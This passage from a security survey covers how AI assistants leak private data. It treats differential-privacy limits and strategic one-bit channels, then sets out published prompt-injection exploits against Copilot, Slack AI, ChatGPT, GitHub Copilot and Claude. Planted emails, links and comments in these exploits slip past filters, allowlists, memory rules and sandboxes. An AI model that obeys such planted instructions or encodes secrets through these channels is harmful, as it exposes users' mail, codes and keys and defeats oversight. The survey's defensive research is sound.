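At ε = 1, ignoring δ, any reply is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely with the item as without it. An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular email is in the inbox can be at most 73% sure after seeing one reply. Someone who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%.

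A limit this tight works well for questions about patterns. For example, the manager might ask how many of 10,000 customer emails complain about late delivery. Removing one email changes the count by at most one, so the software can satisfy ε = 1 by adding a random error with an average size of about one. Reporting 3,201 complaints instead of 3,200 makes no practical difference.

Under the same limit, the assistant can't answer a question about the secret itself. Suppose *D* and *D′* are inboxes with different login codes, and the assistant gives the right code with probability *p*. By the inequality, it must give that same code with probability at least *p*/e when the real code is different. This applies to each of the million codes, and the probabilities of all possible replies can't add up to more than 1, so *p* can be at most about 2.7 in a million. To be right 99% of the time, the assistant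 would need an ε of at least 18.4. If the user and an outsider see the same reply, a limit that hides the code from the outsider also hides it from the user.

Repeated questions also use up the protection, because ten replies at ε = 1 can add up to a total loss of ε = 10. *Private-RAG* (2025) therefore sets one total budget for a series of questions about a private document collection. It tracks the loss with a filter, a test that halts the process before the loss exceeds its limit.

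### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply differential privacy while the model is writing. They use it to paraphrase documents that contain personal details:

1. Software marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. The model calculates probabilities for the next token with every group hidden, then again with each group revealed in turn.
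3. The software blends these probabilities, giving the revealed versions as much weight as the privacy limit allows.
4. It draws a token at random from the blend and repeats the process for the next one.

Thareja and colleagues tested this on court judgments in which people had marked the personal details. The attacker knew the model and the rest of the document, and had to pick the hidden details from five candidates. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the original document, so lower is better and 1 is perfect.

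| Method | Perplexity | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase after removing the marked words | 1.46 | 29% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 27% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| Guessing | – | 20% |

DP-Fusion did far better than earlier differentially private methods, the best of which had a perplexity of 8.44 at a similar level of privacy. But it hardly improved on removing the marked words. A language model rated DP-Fusion's paraphrase better than the one made from the redacted text 56% of the time at the loosest setting and 45% at the strictest.

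The formal guarantee was also weak. The values of ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the guarantee allowed a paraphrase to be 8.9 million times as likely with a group of words as without it. The low attack rates are therefore better evidence of privacy than the guarantee, although a stronger attack might succeed more often. The guarantee covers only marked words, and a standard tagging program missed 3.9% of the words it should have marked. The test used single documents and a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. *DP-MIND* (2026), which deals with private text sent to a remote model, reports that existing methods have fundamental problems with quality and efficiency when contexts reach millions of tokens, as a large inbox could.

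Thareja and colleagues also tried marking untrusted text instead of private text, so that the software limited the attacker's influence on the reply. When they planted instructions in one of several retrieved passages, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models and never at the DP-Fusion settings they highlight. This defence would be harder to use for summarising a stranger's email, because the email has to influence its own summary.

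### When one bit is enough

Even a very narrow channel may be dangerous if the sender can choose what to put in it. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's bill and supposes that the customer can check only whether the amount is plausible. The customer can still limit the leak to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. But a strategic program, unlike an ordinary one, has a reason to use that capacity for the most damaging part of the data. If the sender and receiver already understand which fact matters, the message has to carry only that fact's value, so one bit could reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

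Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on bits also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy is the average amount of information someone gains by learning a fact. It is one bit for a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and about 0.08 bits for whether someone has a diagnosis that 1% of people have. A channel that reliably carries a yes or no is therefore too wide in both cases. The third condition is easier to meet when the harm is spread over many bits, as in a long product design. Schroeder de Witt concludes that the developer would have to remove the channel to protect a single damaging fact.

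Differential privacy partly addresses this, because its limit applies to every fact about the protected item, including the one a strategic sender would choose. At ε = 1, one reply can raise an outsider's certainty about the diagnosis from 50% to at most 73%. But ten such replies could multiply the odds by about 22,000, so differential privacy helps only if the outsider sees few of them.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is theoretical, and some of its evidence on whether AI agents can coordinate secretly is preliminary. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that earlier researchers measured leaks by their value to an attacker instead of by the number of bits, and presents the sender's freedom to choose the most harmful fact as the new point. On this view, the problem should get worse as models improve, because the planning and shared knowledge that make them useful also help them choose and encode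 a message. Better monitoring mainly narrows the channel, which may not reduce the harm.

An assistant that leaks by accident, like the one that told John's manager about his job search, has no strategy for revealing the most damaging fact in a user's mail. An instruction planted in an email can supply one. The attacker can decide in advance which fact to ask for and which visible choice will stand for each answer. The email then provides both the strategy and the shared knowledge, so the first two conditions fail as soon as the model follows the instruction. Similarly, in Dongol's threat model, the attacker chooses which text the model treats as instructions, and what the model sends can depend on everything in its memory. A model with a backdoor could have learned such a code in training and wouldn't need the email.

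Most planted instructions are much cruder than this, and recent models refuse most attacks. But an attacker who knows that the purchasing manager is negotiating needs only one bit to learn whether the manager would pay more than the current offer. Ten one-bit answers, each halving the remaining range, would place the manager's highest price in one of 1,024 bands. The attack works only if the price is in the model's context, so a developer who can't narrow the channel below one bit can still keep the price out of any session in which the model reads the supplier's mail.

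## Do display filters hold? The record from 2023 to 2026

An attacker has to leak data a few bits at a time only when easier routes are closed. In the best-documented attacks they were open, and researchers copied whole phrases into a web address that the client should have blocked. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Since June 2025, researchers have published three attacks that got data past its display filters: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Each attack sent the data to a Microsoft service that the browser could contact, and the service passed it on.

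### The first fixes, in 2023

Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, and the companies chose different remedies. In the Bing Chat attack, which began with text on a web page, no filter stopped the browser from loading the image. According to the blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April and Microsoft fixed it by 15 June, though a later post on the blog places the fix in May. After the fix, Rehberger found that images loaded only from four Bing domains, which Bing Chat used for pictures it had generated. One was the main Bing search site.

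OpenAI learned of the same leak in ChatGPT on 9 April and decided not to fix it, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. It reversed the decision that December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger demonstrated the leak live the day before the first protections appeared and received a volunteer's conversation on his server.

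In the attack on Claude, instructions in a file the user had uploaded made the model add the earlier conversation to an image address. Anthropic closed the report on 26 July, two weeks after receiving it. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* says that Claude stopped displaying images automatically and required the user to click "Show Image" first. Clicking still sends the request. Rehberger considered the fix imperfect but agreed that it stopped the automatic leak.

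### Slack AI, in 2024

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's workspace, including those in private channels that the person asking can read. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* describes how Slack AI could leak an API key, a password that programs use, from a private channel. The attacker posts instructions in a public channel. The victim doesn't have to be a member of that channel, because Slack AI searches all public channels. When the victim asks about the key, Slack AI also retrieves the attacker's message and follows the instructions.

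The reply then included a link with the key in its address. Slack AI had no rule against such a link, and clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server log, as Candid.Technology's *Slack AI vulnerable to prompt injection* explains.

Slack replied to PromptArmor that all members of a workspace can search its public channels and that this was "intended behavior". That reasonably describes an ordinary search engine, which lists messages, but Slack AI put a stranger's message and a private key into one context and wrote a single answer from both. Salesforce, which owns Slack, later said that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It also stressed that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace. But on 14 August Slack had given the assistant access to files and direct messages. Candid.Technology points out that files could then carry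 planted instructions too, and employees often upload files that outsiders wrote.

### EchoLeak, in June 2025

Only employees can use a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot, but anyone can email them. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, used this to build the first published zero-click attack that leaks data from a widely used assistant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains the attack in detail.

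Copilot reads an email only if its search engine retrieves it as relevant to the user's question. Such search engines usually convert each passage of text into an embedding, which is a point in a mathematical space, and return the passages closest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions would retrieve it. The team therefore sent a very long email divided into sections. Each section had a heading that presented it as a complete guide to some office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. A search engine that splits long emails into pieces would store each section at a different point.

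The team had also considered a subtler method, adding or swapping a few characters in the text. This barely affects how a language model reads the text but can move its embedding a long way. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't choose alterations that would cover the embedding space well. But the plain headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

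Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for planted instructions. The team addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic training data, since planted instructions can be about almost any subject, in almost any tone or language.

**Getting past the link filter.** Copilot filtered links to outside sites out of its replies. The filter caught the common Markdown notation, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed the reference style, in which the address appears on a separate line. Reference-style links therefore stayed clickable and could leak data with one click. The filter also missed reference-style images, so the leak no longer needed a click.

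**Getting past the CSP.** The CSP still stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries for image sources, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. The team searched the permitted sites for one that would fetch an address on request. It found a SharePoint function that did so, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Microsoft Teams address that did the same without requiring an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the private text.

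Copilot normally cites the emails it uses. The planted email contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

The attacker's instructions were to find the most sensitive item in the context, so the attacker didn't have to know what the victim's files contained. The context could include the chat history and anything Copilot had retrieved from mail, documents or Teams. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to use data from inside it. The case study *EchoLeak* recommends access control based on where data came from, alongside a stricter CSP.

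The filters made the attack harder. Without the CSP, the reference-style image would have been enough, and the victim would have had to accept an invitation if the team had not found the Teams address. But the team got past each obstacle with some more searching, and it needed only one attack that worked. Ravia says that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the leak. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected, and it fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published.

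### SearchLeak, in June 2026

A year later Varonis, a data-security company, found a way to leak data from Copilot's enterprise search page using instructions in a link rather than an email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the page's web address could include a search query. When someone opened the link, Copilot treated the query as a prompt and carried it out. An attacker could write the prompt, put it in a link to Microsoft's own site and send the link to the victim by any means.

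This entry point weakens some of the protections that work against planted emails. The attacker's text arrives as user input, so an instruction hierarchy gives the model no reason to refuse it, and information-flow control would usually mislabel it as trusted. A company's link scanner would find only a Microsoft address.

Once the victim had clicked, the rest was automatic:

1. Copilot searched the victim's mail and placed the title of an email in an image address.
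2. The browser displayed the reply piece by piece as the model wrote it. It met the image tag and sent the request at once.
3. When the model had finished, Microsoft's sanitiser wrapped the reply so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text. The request had already gone.
4. The request went to Bing, which the CSP permitted. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture in order to analyse it, so Bing contacted the attacker's server.

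The sanitiser worked as designed, but it ran too late. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Varonis recommends sanitising each piece of the reply as the client renders it. It also recommends checking every allowlisted site for functions that fetch an address supplied by a user.

Email titles often contain login codes. In Varonis' example, the attacker's log shows a six-digit security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often remain valid for several minutes, which gives an attacker watching the log enough time to use them. The attack could also target meeting details or any file the victim was allowed to open.

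Varonis had used the same entry point before. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft fixed that flaw in January 2026, after a report in August 2025. Varonis was surprised that the technique still worked on the enterprise product. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and reported no exploitation.

### How much a click should count

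Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry for SearchLeak, rates the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's own scale but only medium, at 6.5 out of 10, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula used across the industry. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the flaw at 7.5, which counts as high.

The two scores differ only because of the click. For a flaw like SearchLeak, version 3.1 of the formula adds an impact value to a value for how easily someone can exploit the flaw, then rounds up to the next tenth. Everyone agreed on the impact value, about 3.60.

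| Does the victim have to do something? | Impact | Ease of exploitation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (Microsoft) | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| No (NVD) | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reported both scores, 6.5 and 7.5, on 16 June. The Next Web disputed the 7.5 because it found 6.5 in both Microsoft's and NVD's entries. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) logged NVD's change from 6.5 to 7.5 on 19 June. The Next Web may have checked before that change, but this doesn't explain why Expert Insights reported 7.5 three days earlier. Microsoft's 6.5 fits the facts better because the victim had to open the attacker's link.

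EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3. Needing a click lowers SearchLeak's score by only one point, so most of the gap between the two scores must come from other judgements made in rating the attacks.

The scores don't settle whether a leak that needs a click is a vulnerability, and companies have treated such leaks inconsistently. In 2023, Anthropic accepted requiring a click as a sufficient fix for its image leak. Slack at first defended the search behaviour behind its link leak, then patched the problem. Microsoft gave a one-click leak its highest severity rating. A vendor can fairly argue that the browser is supposed to send an address to the site it names, and that a person who clicks has made a choice. Willison's definition of the lethal trifecta, however, counts any clickable link as a way for data to leave.

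Requiring a click is a meaningful safeguard only if the user can tell beforehand what the click will send and to whom. In the Slack AI attack, the private data was already in the link, so a careful user could have seen the key in the address, and a warning page could have displayed it. The SearchLeak link contained no private data and led to a genuine Microsoft site, so even a victim who inspected it closely could not have learned that clicking would disclose an email. Varonis advises users to look for long encoded text in links to Microsoft 365, but few people will do that reliably.

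### CoSnitch, in August 2026

Varonis followed SearchLeak with CoSnitch, another attack on Microsoft Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack used malicious web addresses and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. The Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8 and lists automatic execution of a prompt, data theft and persistent memory poisoning, which means planting text in the notes an assistant keeps between conversations.

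Even if a display filter blocks an image in one reply, the planted text gives the attacker another chance in the next conversation.

### ReLeak, in December 2026

The team behind EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new zero-click attacks on 3 December. All of them began as EchoLeak had, with an email from outside. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the email could sit unread until the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the message. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three. The routes out were different:

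| Route | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the reply | Bing, after the victim's browser loaded the image | 15 November |
| Link inside a generated file | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | 11 November |
| Code sandbox | A program that Copilot ran | 17 September |

The image route most resembles the earlier attacks. Copilot put confidential text in an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing forwarded the text. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the research, points out that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak by early June, and Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August. That fix evidently left some way to relay data through Bing. The new route remained open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it.

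In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved the file to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint. Antipov reports that Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A sanitiser or CSP in the chat window could not have helped, because the chat window never made the request. The same was true of the leak through OpenAI's log viewer. The file attack counts as a leak through an answer only in products where the assistant can deliver its answer as a document.

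The third attack sent data out through Copilot's code sandbox rather than through an answer. Copilot can run Python code in this isolated environment, which has no network access according to Microsoft's documentation. The team broke the isolation, and the code sent the data directly to an outside server. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6. According to Antipov, the original score was 7.4. The CVSS formula raises a score by exactly that much when an assessor decides that the victim doesn't have to do anything, provided the flaw also affects systems beyond the vulnerable one. That may be why the score was revised, and if so, the question of whether the victim has to click changed a ReLeak score as well.

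Cato's researchers found these flaws using AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under human direction. The EchoLeak team had found its Teams relay by searching through Microsoft's services by hand. If software can do much of that search, a filter with one obscure gap will protect its users for less time than it used to.

Faisal quotes Cato's claim that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but the return of the Bing relay supports the claim.

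### Why the filters failed

The sanitisers had flaws that a developer can fix. EchoLeak got through because the filter searched the Markdown text for familiar patterns instead of checking the finished HTML. SearchLeak got through because the filter ran after the browser had received the reply. Sanitising the HTML of each piece of the reply before sending it to the browser would have avoided both mistakes.

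A more basic problem with the allowlists is that permitted sites can contact other servers. The policy that Ravia published in 2025 allowed Teams, SharePoint and Bing because Microsoft owns them, but all three had functions that would contact any server an attacker named. Superhuman's policy had a related flaw in allowing Google Forms. To be sure that an allowlist is safe, a developer would have to examine every function on every permitted site, including all the subdomains that a wildcard covers, and repeat the work whenever one of those sites adds a feature.

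Bing shows that an allowlist is hard to secure even for a company that owns both the assistant and the permitted site. Bing was on the allowlist for Bing Chat in 2023 and for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, and two attacks in 2026 used it as a relay. The Next Web concluded that each new Copilot attack had bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. That conclusion is too strong for the sanitisers, which failed in unrelated ways, but it fits the allowlist better because closing one relay left the others available.

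The exact-address rules of OpenAI and Anthropic would have blocked the Teams and Bing images, because the model had just composed their addresses. Google's removal of outside images would also have worked. The check would still have to run before the reply reaches the browser, since an address check that ran as late as Microsoft's sanitiser would also have been too late. It would also have to cover any program that processes the assistant's files. It would not stop attacks such as CamoLeak and ZombieAgent, which spelled out data by choosing among addresses fixed in advance.

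The record is therefore evidence against trusting whole sites and against filtering late. It isn't evidence that every fixed rule fails, because these products didn't use the stricter rules.

### What goes unreported

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often display filters fail, because researchers usually publish only the attacks that work. Most filters that withstood testing are therefore missing from the record, and readers can't distinguish them from filters that nobody tested.

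Microsoft's prominence in the record also doesn't show whether Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Copilot has access to a great deal of corporate mail, which makes it an attractive target for researchers, and Microsoft publishes entries for flaws in its online services even when customers have nothing to install. Its SearchLeak entry states that the purpose is "to provide further transparency". If another company repaired a similar leak silently, the leak would not appear in the record.

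The lack of reported victims is only partly reassuring. Salesforce reported no evidence of unauthorised access through Slack AI, Microsoft reported no affected customers for EchoLeak and no exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Criminals may well have found simpler ways to steal mail, but these attacks also leave few signs for a victim to notice. EchoLeak suppressed the citation that would have pointed to the planted email, and a SearchLeak victim might have seen an odd reply for a moment.

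Nexo Causal, which covers digital forensics, suggests that investigators look at emails from outside, replies that contain image addresses, the browser's requests to outside domains, and Copilot's searches of mail and files. The browser's requests would reveal little about the Bing attacks, because the browser contacted only a Microsoft site. In the generated-file attack, the request came from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the company's network. A company would need to have kept Copilot's logs and would have to match an email with a reply in them.

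Public risk estimates don't fill the gap. For SearchLeak, vuln.today lists a 0.08% probability of exploitation under EPSS, a system that predicts whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. The site also records that someone had published exploit code. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the estimate or the code appeared, so the low figure applies only to the period after the fix, not to the months when the flaw was open and only the people who had found it knew about it.

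## Can data leave through a choice among permitted addresses?

The exact-address rules of OpenAI and Anthropic stop a model from putting private data into a new address, but the model still chooses which permitted address to use. An attacker can use that choice to encode private data. Suppose a planted email lists ten pictures on the attacker's server, one for each digit, and tells the assistant to display the ones that spell out the purchasing manager's highest price. If the price is 480, the browser requests pictures 4, 8 and 0, and the attacker reads the price from the order of the requests in the server's log. The attacker wrote all ten addresses before the conversation began, so none contains private data.

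Rehberger tried this in December 2023 against OpenAI's first address check. Embrace The Red reports that he tested 36 picture addresses, one for each letter and digit, and that nine passed, which was enough to leak the word "hi".

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes an attack on a rule that let ChatGPT open an address only if the prompt contained it. Schwartzman hid instructions in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into the chat. The instructions listed one address for each age range and told ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. The user didn't need to have stated their age, because ChatGPT could infer it from a remark about leaving school or retiring.

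To leak longer values such as postal codes, Schwartzman relied on ChatGPT accepting a listed address even when its end was cut off. Each digit had its own address, and the length of the part ChatGPT opened gave the digit's value. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so one prompt could leak ten digits. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes the same weakness in ChatGPT's check on images, which amounted to searching the conversation for the address. Requiring the whole address to match blocks shortened addresses, but an attacker can still list a separate address for every character.

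### CamoLeak

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a June 2025 attack in which data left through a reply from GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers developers' questions about code stored on GitHub. The attacker put instructions in a hidden comment on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Readers couldn't see the comment, but Copilot read it when anyone asked about the pull request, and Copilot had the same access to private code as the person asking.

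GitHub's content security policy blocked images from outside servers. GitHub shows outside images through its own proxy, Camo, which fetches an image only if the address carries a cryptographic signature from GitHub. Copilot couldn't produce these signatures, so it couldn't turn private text into a working address.

But anyone could submit an image's address to GitHub's programming interface and get a signed one back. The researcher got a signed address for every letter and symbol, listed them in the hidden comment, and asked Copilot to play a game in which it drew the private text as a row of images. The victim's browser requested the images in order, and Camo fetched each one from the researcher's server. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing unusual.

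The attack complied with the signature rule but would have broken an exact-address rule. A browser might not request an image again once it has loaded it, so repeated letters could go missing. The researcher therefore had Copilot add a random number to the end of each signed address, and Camo evidently accepted the addition. Under an exact-address rule, the attacker would have needed several signed addresses for each letter, which is only a little more work.

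Legit Security reports no limit on how much text could leak this way. The researcher extracted the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project and, in another test, the result of searching the victim's code for a cloud-service key. The flaw in Copilot Chat that allowed this scored 9.6 on the CVSS severity scale. GitHub had fixed it by 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. The fix didn't address another leak the researcher had demonstrated, in which Copilot put encoded private code in a link for the victim to click.

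### ZombieAgent

ZombieAgent mainly used ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) explains that OpenAI had responded to an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, by forbidding ChatGPT to modify addresses, so it could open them only exactly as provided.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo bypassed this rule with an email that listed an address for each letter and digit, plus one for spaces. When the user next asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and opened the addresses that spelled out private data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any answer. Babo also leaked data through images in the reply, but found this method less reliable and easier to block.

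To keep the characters in order, Babo supplied a separate address for each character in each position. Covering 26 letters and ten digits in ten positions requires 360 addresses. Ten characters sent this way can carry up to 51.7 bits, and the attacker can then send the next ten.

Radware doesn't say how much data could leave in total, but reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack. The leak could also continue into later conversations. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they were stored in its memory. Babo got around this by using a shared file to plant a memory containing an instruction to reread the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message. The email supplied the addresses.

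OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Babo's report. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed. The public-index check that OpenAI described six weeks later doesn't rule out the attack, because an attacker can get the whole list indexed first.

Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's paper on the check acknowledges this problem, and that a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed addresses. An attacker could also assign a different meaning to each of thousands of pages. With 4,000 addresses, each request would carry about 12 bits, compared with 5.2 for 36 addresses.

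Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) shows that an attacker can deliberately get such pages indexed. ChatGPT's check at the time always accepted addresses on bing.com, and Bing's search results use fixed bing.com addresses that redirect to the pages they list. Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter, then made ChatGPT spell out private data by including the matching bing.com addresses as images in its reply.

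### Claude's web fetch tool

Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which Willison reported in July 2026, depended entirely on a fetch tool whose address rule let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that supposedly needed proof of who Claude's user was, with instructions to find the user's profile by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Every page had a new set of links, so Claude could spell out a name by following them, without ever writing an address. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

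Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. A post on the dyb blog estimates that this involved at most 143 bits of data. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so each fetch carried up to 4.75 bits, and the three facts came to about 30 characters.

An image in a reply can't lead to a new set of links in this way, because the model never sees what the server sends back. The attacker has to supply every image address in advance, as in CamoLeak.

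Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. An attacker could still try to get a set of pages into Claude's search results. The attack is simpler against products that developers build with the tool. The tool also accepts addresses returned by a developer's own mail tool, so a planted email could supply all the addresses the attacker needs.

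### Comparing the fixes

GitHub's fix is to load no images, so the model has none to choose among. This completely stops the automatic leak through the reply, but links, link previews and fetch tools need their own controls. The user loses charts, screenshots and photographs, which probably matters little in answers about code but more in a summary of a supplier's catalogue.

**Allowing only addresses known before the conversation** stops an attacker from creating new pages as the conversation goes on, as Paul did, but not from publishing a full set beforehand. It also makes browsing harder. Since Anthropic's change, Claude can't go from a supplier's home page to the price list it links to, unless a search returns the list or the user pastes in its address. OpenAI's check shows the user extra warnings instead.

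**Capping the number of requests.** Rehberger suggested in 2023 that OpenAI limit each reply to one image or a handful. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of fetches, and the example Willison quotes sets the cap at five. If each page has 27 links, five fetches can follow 14.3 million different sequences of links, more than enough to identify a six-digit login code.

Rehberger later suggested that ChatGPT also refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or that it reuse a stored copy of the page for a few minutes. The table shows how much data ten requests could carry with and without such a rule, if every character is equally likely.

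| Addresses the attacker supplies | Repeat requests | Attacker sees the order | Bits carried by ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, one for each character | Allowed | Yes | 51.7 |
| 36, one for each character | Refused | Yes | 49.7 |
| 36, one for each character | Refused | No | 27.9 |
| 360, one for each character in each position | Refused | No | 51.7 |

Refusing repeated addresses makes little difference while the attacker can see the order, and Babo's numbered addresses bypass both restrictions. All four figures exceed the 19.9 bits in a login code. With 36 addresses, even four images could carry the code. A tighter cap would prevent research that needs dozens of pages, and an attack that persists in memory could still collect a few more bits from every reply.

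A program can hide the model's choice of address by fetching everything regardless of that choice. For example, if a mail program copies every picture when an email arrives, the attacker's server receives the same requests whatever the private data is. This is a form of the masking Lampson proposed. The stored web pages in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode similarly hide which page ChatGPT has chosen.

Senders would learn that the mailbox is in use, since every picture they sent would produce a request. Fetching every link would be riskier, because opening some links does something, such as confirming a subscription. The method also wouldn't work for a site like Paul's, where each page leads to 27 more. To hide a choice of ten letters, the software would have to fetch about 206 trillion pages at the last step alone.

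### Measuring the leak

To choose among these rules, a developer needs to know how many bits an attacker can extract from one conversation under each of them. The accounts of CamoLeak, ZombieAgent and Paul's attack show what researchers stole, not the most that each rule would allow. The arithmetic above gives upper limits, but an attacker could get less because the model may refuse the instructions or make mistakes in following them. Schwartzman found in 2024 that ChatGPT often opened the wrong addresses unless it first ran a program to work out the right ones.

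*Silent Egress* (2026) measured a related attack, in which an agent automatically previews a web address and finds planted instructions there. The attack caused an unwanted outside request about 89% of the time. Splitting the secret across several requests cut Leak@1, a measure of successful leaks, by 73%.

A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that proportionally less information escapes. If a model picks the wrong one of *n* links with probability *e*, and all wrong links are equally likely, each request can still carry

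log₂ *n* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂(*e*/(*n* − 1)) bits.

With Paul's 27 links and one mistake in every ten choices, each choice would carry about 3.8 bits instead of 4.75. The chance of spelling all 30 characters correctly would be only 4%, so a test that counted only perfect copies would make the defence look strong. But the attacker would still receive about four-fifths of the information, and could easily correct a misspelled city or employer.

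A better test would place random secrets in the assistant's context, let an adaptive attacker prepare any addresses the rule permits, and measure how many bits the attacker could recover from the requests, including their order and timing. Testers would need to record the network traffic, because checks on the assistant's output missed 95% of the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*. They would also need to repeat the test over several conversations with memory switched on, and count how many legitimate pages and pictures each rule blocked.

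## Can an answer without links or images leak?

If a client shows replies as plain text, with no images, links or previews, displaying a reply does not contact an outside server. An outsider can then learn something only by reading the text or watching it cross the network. Researchers have still demonstrated four kinds of leak. The assistant may answer the wrong person, invisible characters in the reply may carry data, the choice of words may encode data, and the encrypted traffic may reveal the topic.

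### The wrong reader

Some assistants answer people other than their owner. A supplier might write to a purchasing manager's assistant, which would have to decide what the supplier may know. If the assistant leaked data in its answer, the supplier would receive it without needing any access beyond the conversation.

An assistant that refuses to reveal a fact may still reveal it by leaving it in a text it edits. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant that knows a man's mental-health diagnosis, which his ex-wife wants to learn. She puts a mixture of true and invented entries about him on a shared page and asks the assistant to clean it up by deleting any that don't match its records. The assistant writes nothing private, but it deletes the invented entries, so she learns that the remaining ones are true.

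The attacker needs a list of plausible guesses and a page to read afterwards. Shim and colleagues tested agents that could edit shared pages, but an assistant that only replies could leak the same facts by returning a corrected list. Each entry it keeps or drops can reveal one bit, so twenty well-chosen statements, such as "the code is above 500,000", would be enough to work out a six-digit login code.

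The attack uses no planted instructions, so training a model to ignore them doesn't protect against it. The researchers tried it on five defences that depend on a model's judgement. Three were prompts from SPR, a method that repeatedly improves attacks and defences against each other. Under the second SPR prompt, the assistant must check who is asking, then wait for consent from the person the data is about. But it does this only if it recognises a request for information, and a request to clean up a page doesn't look like one.

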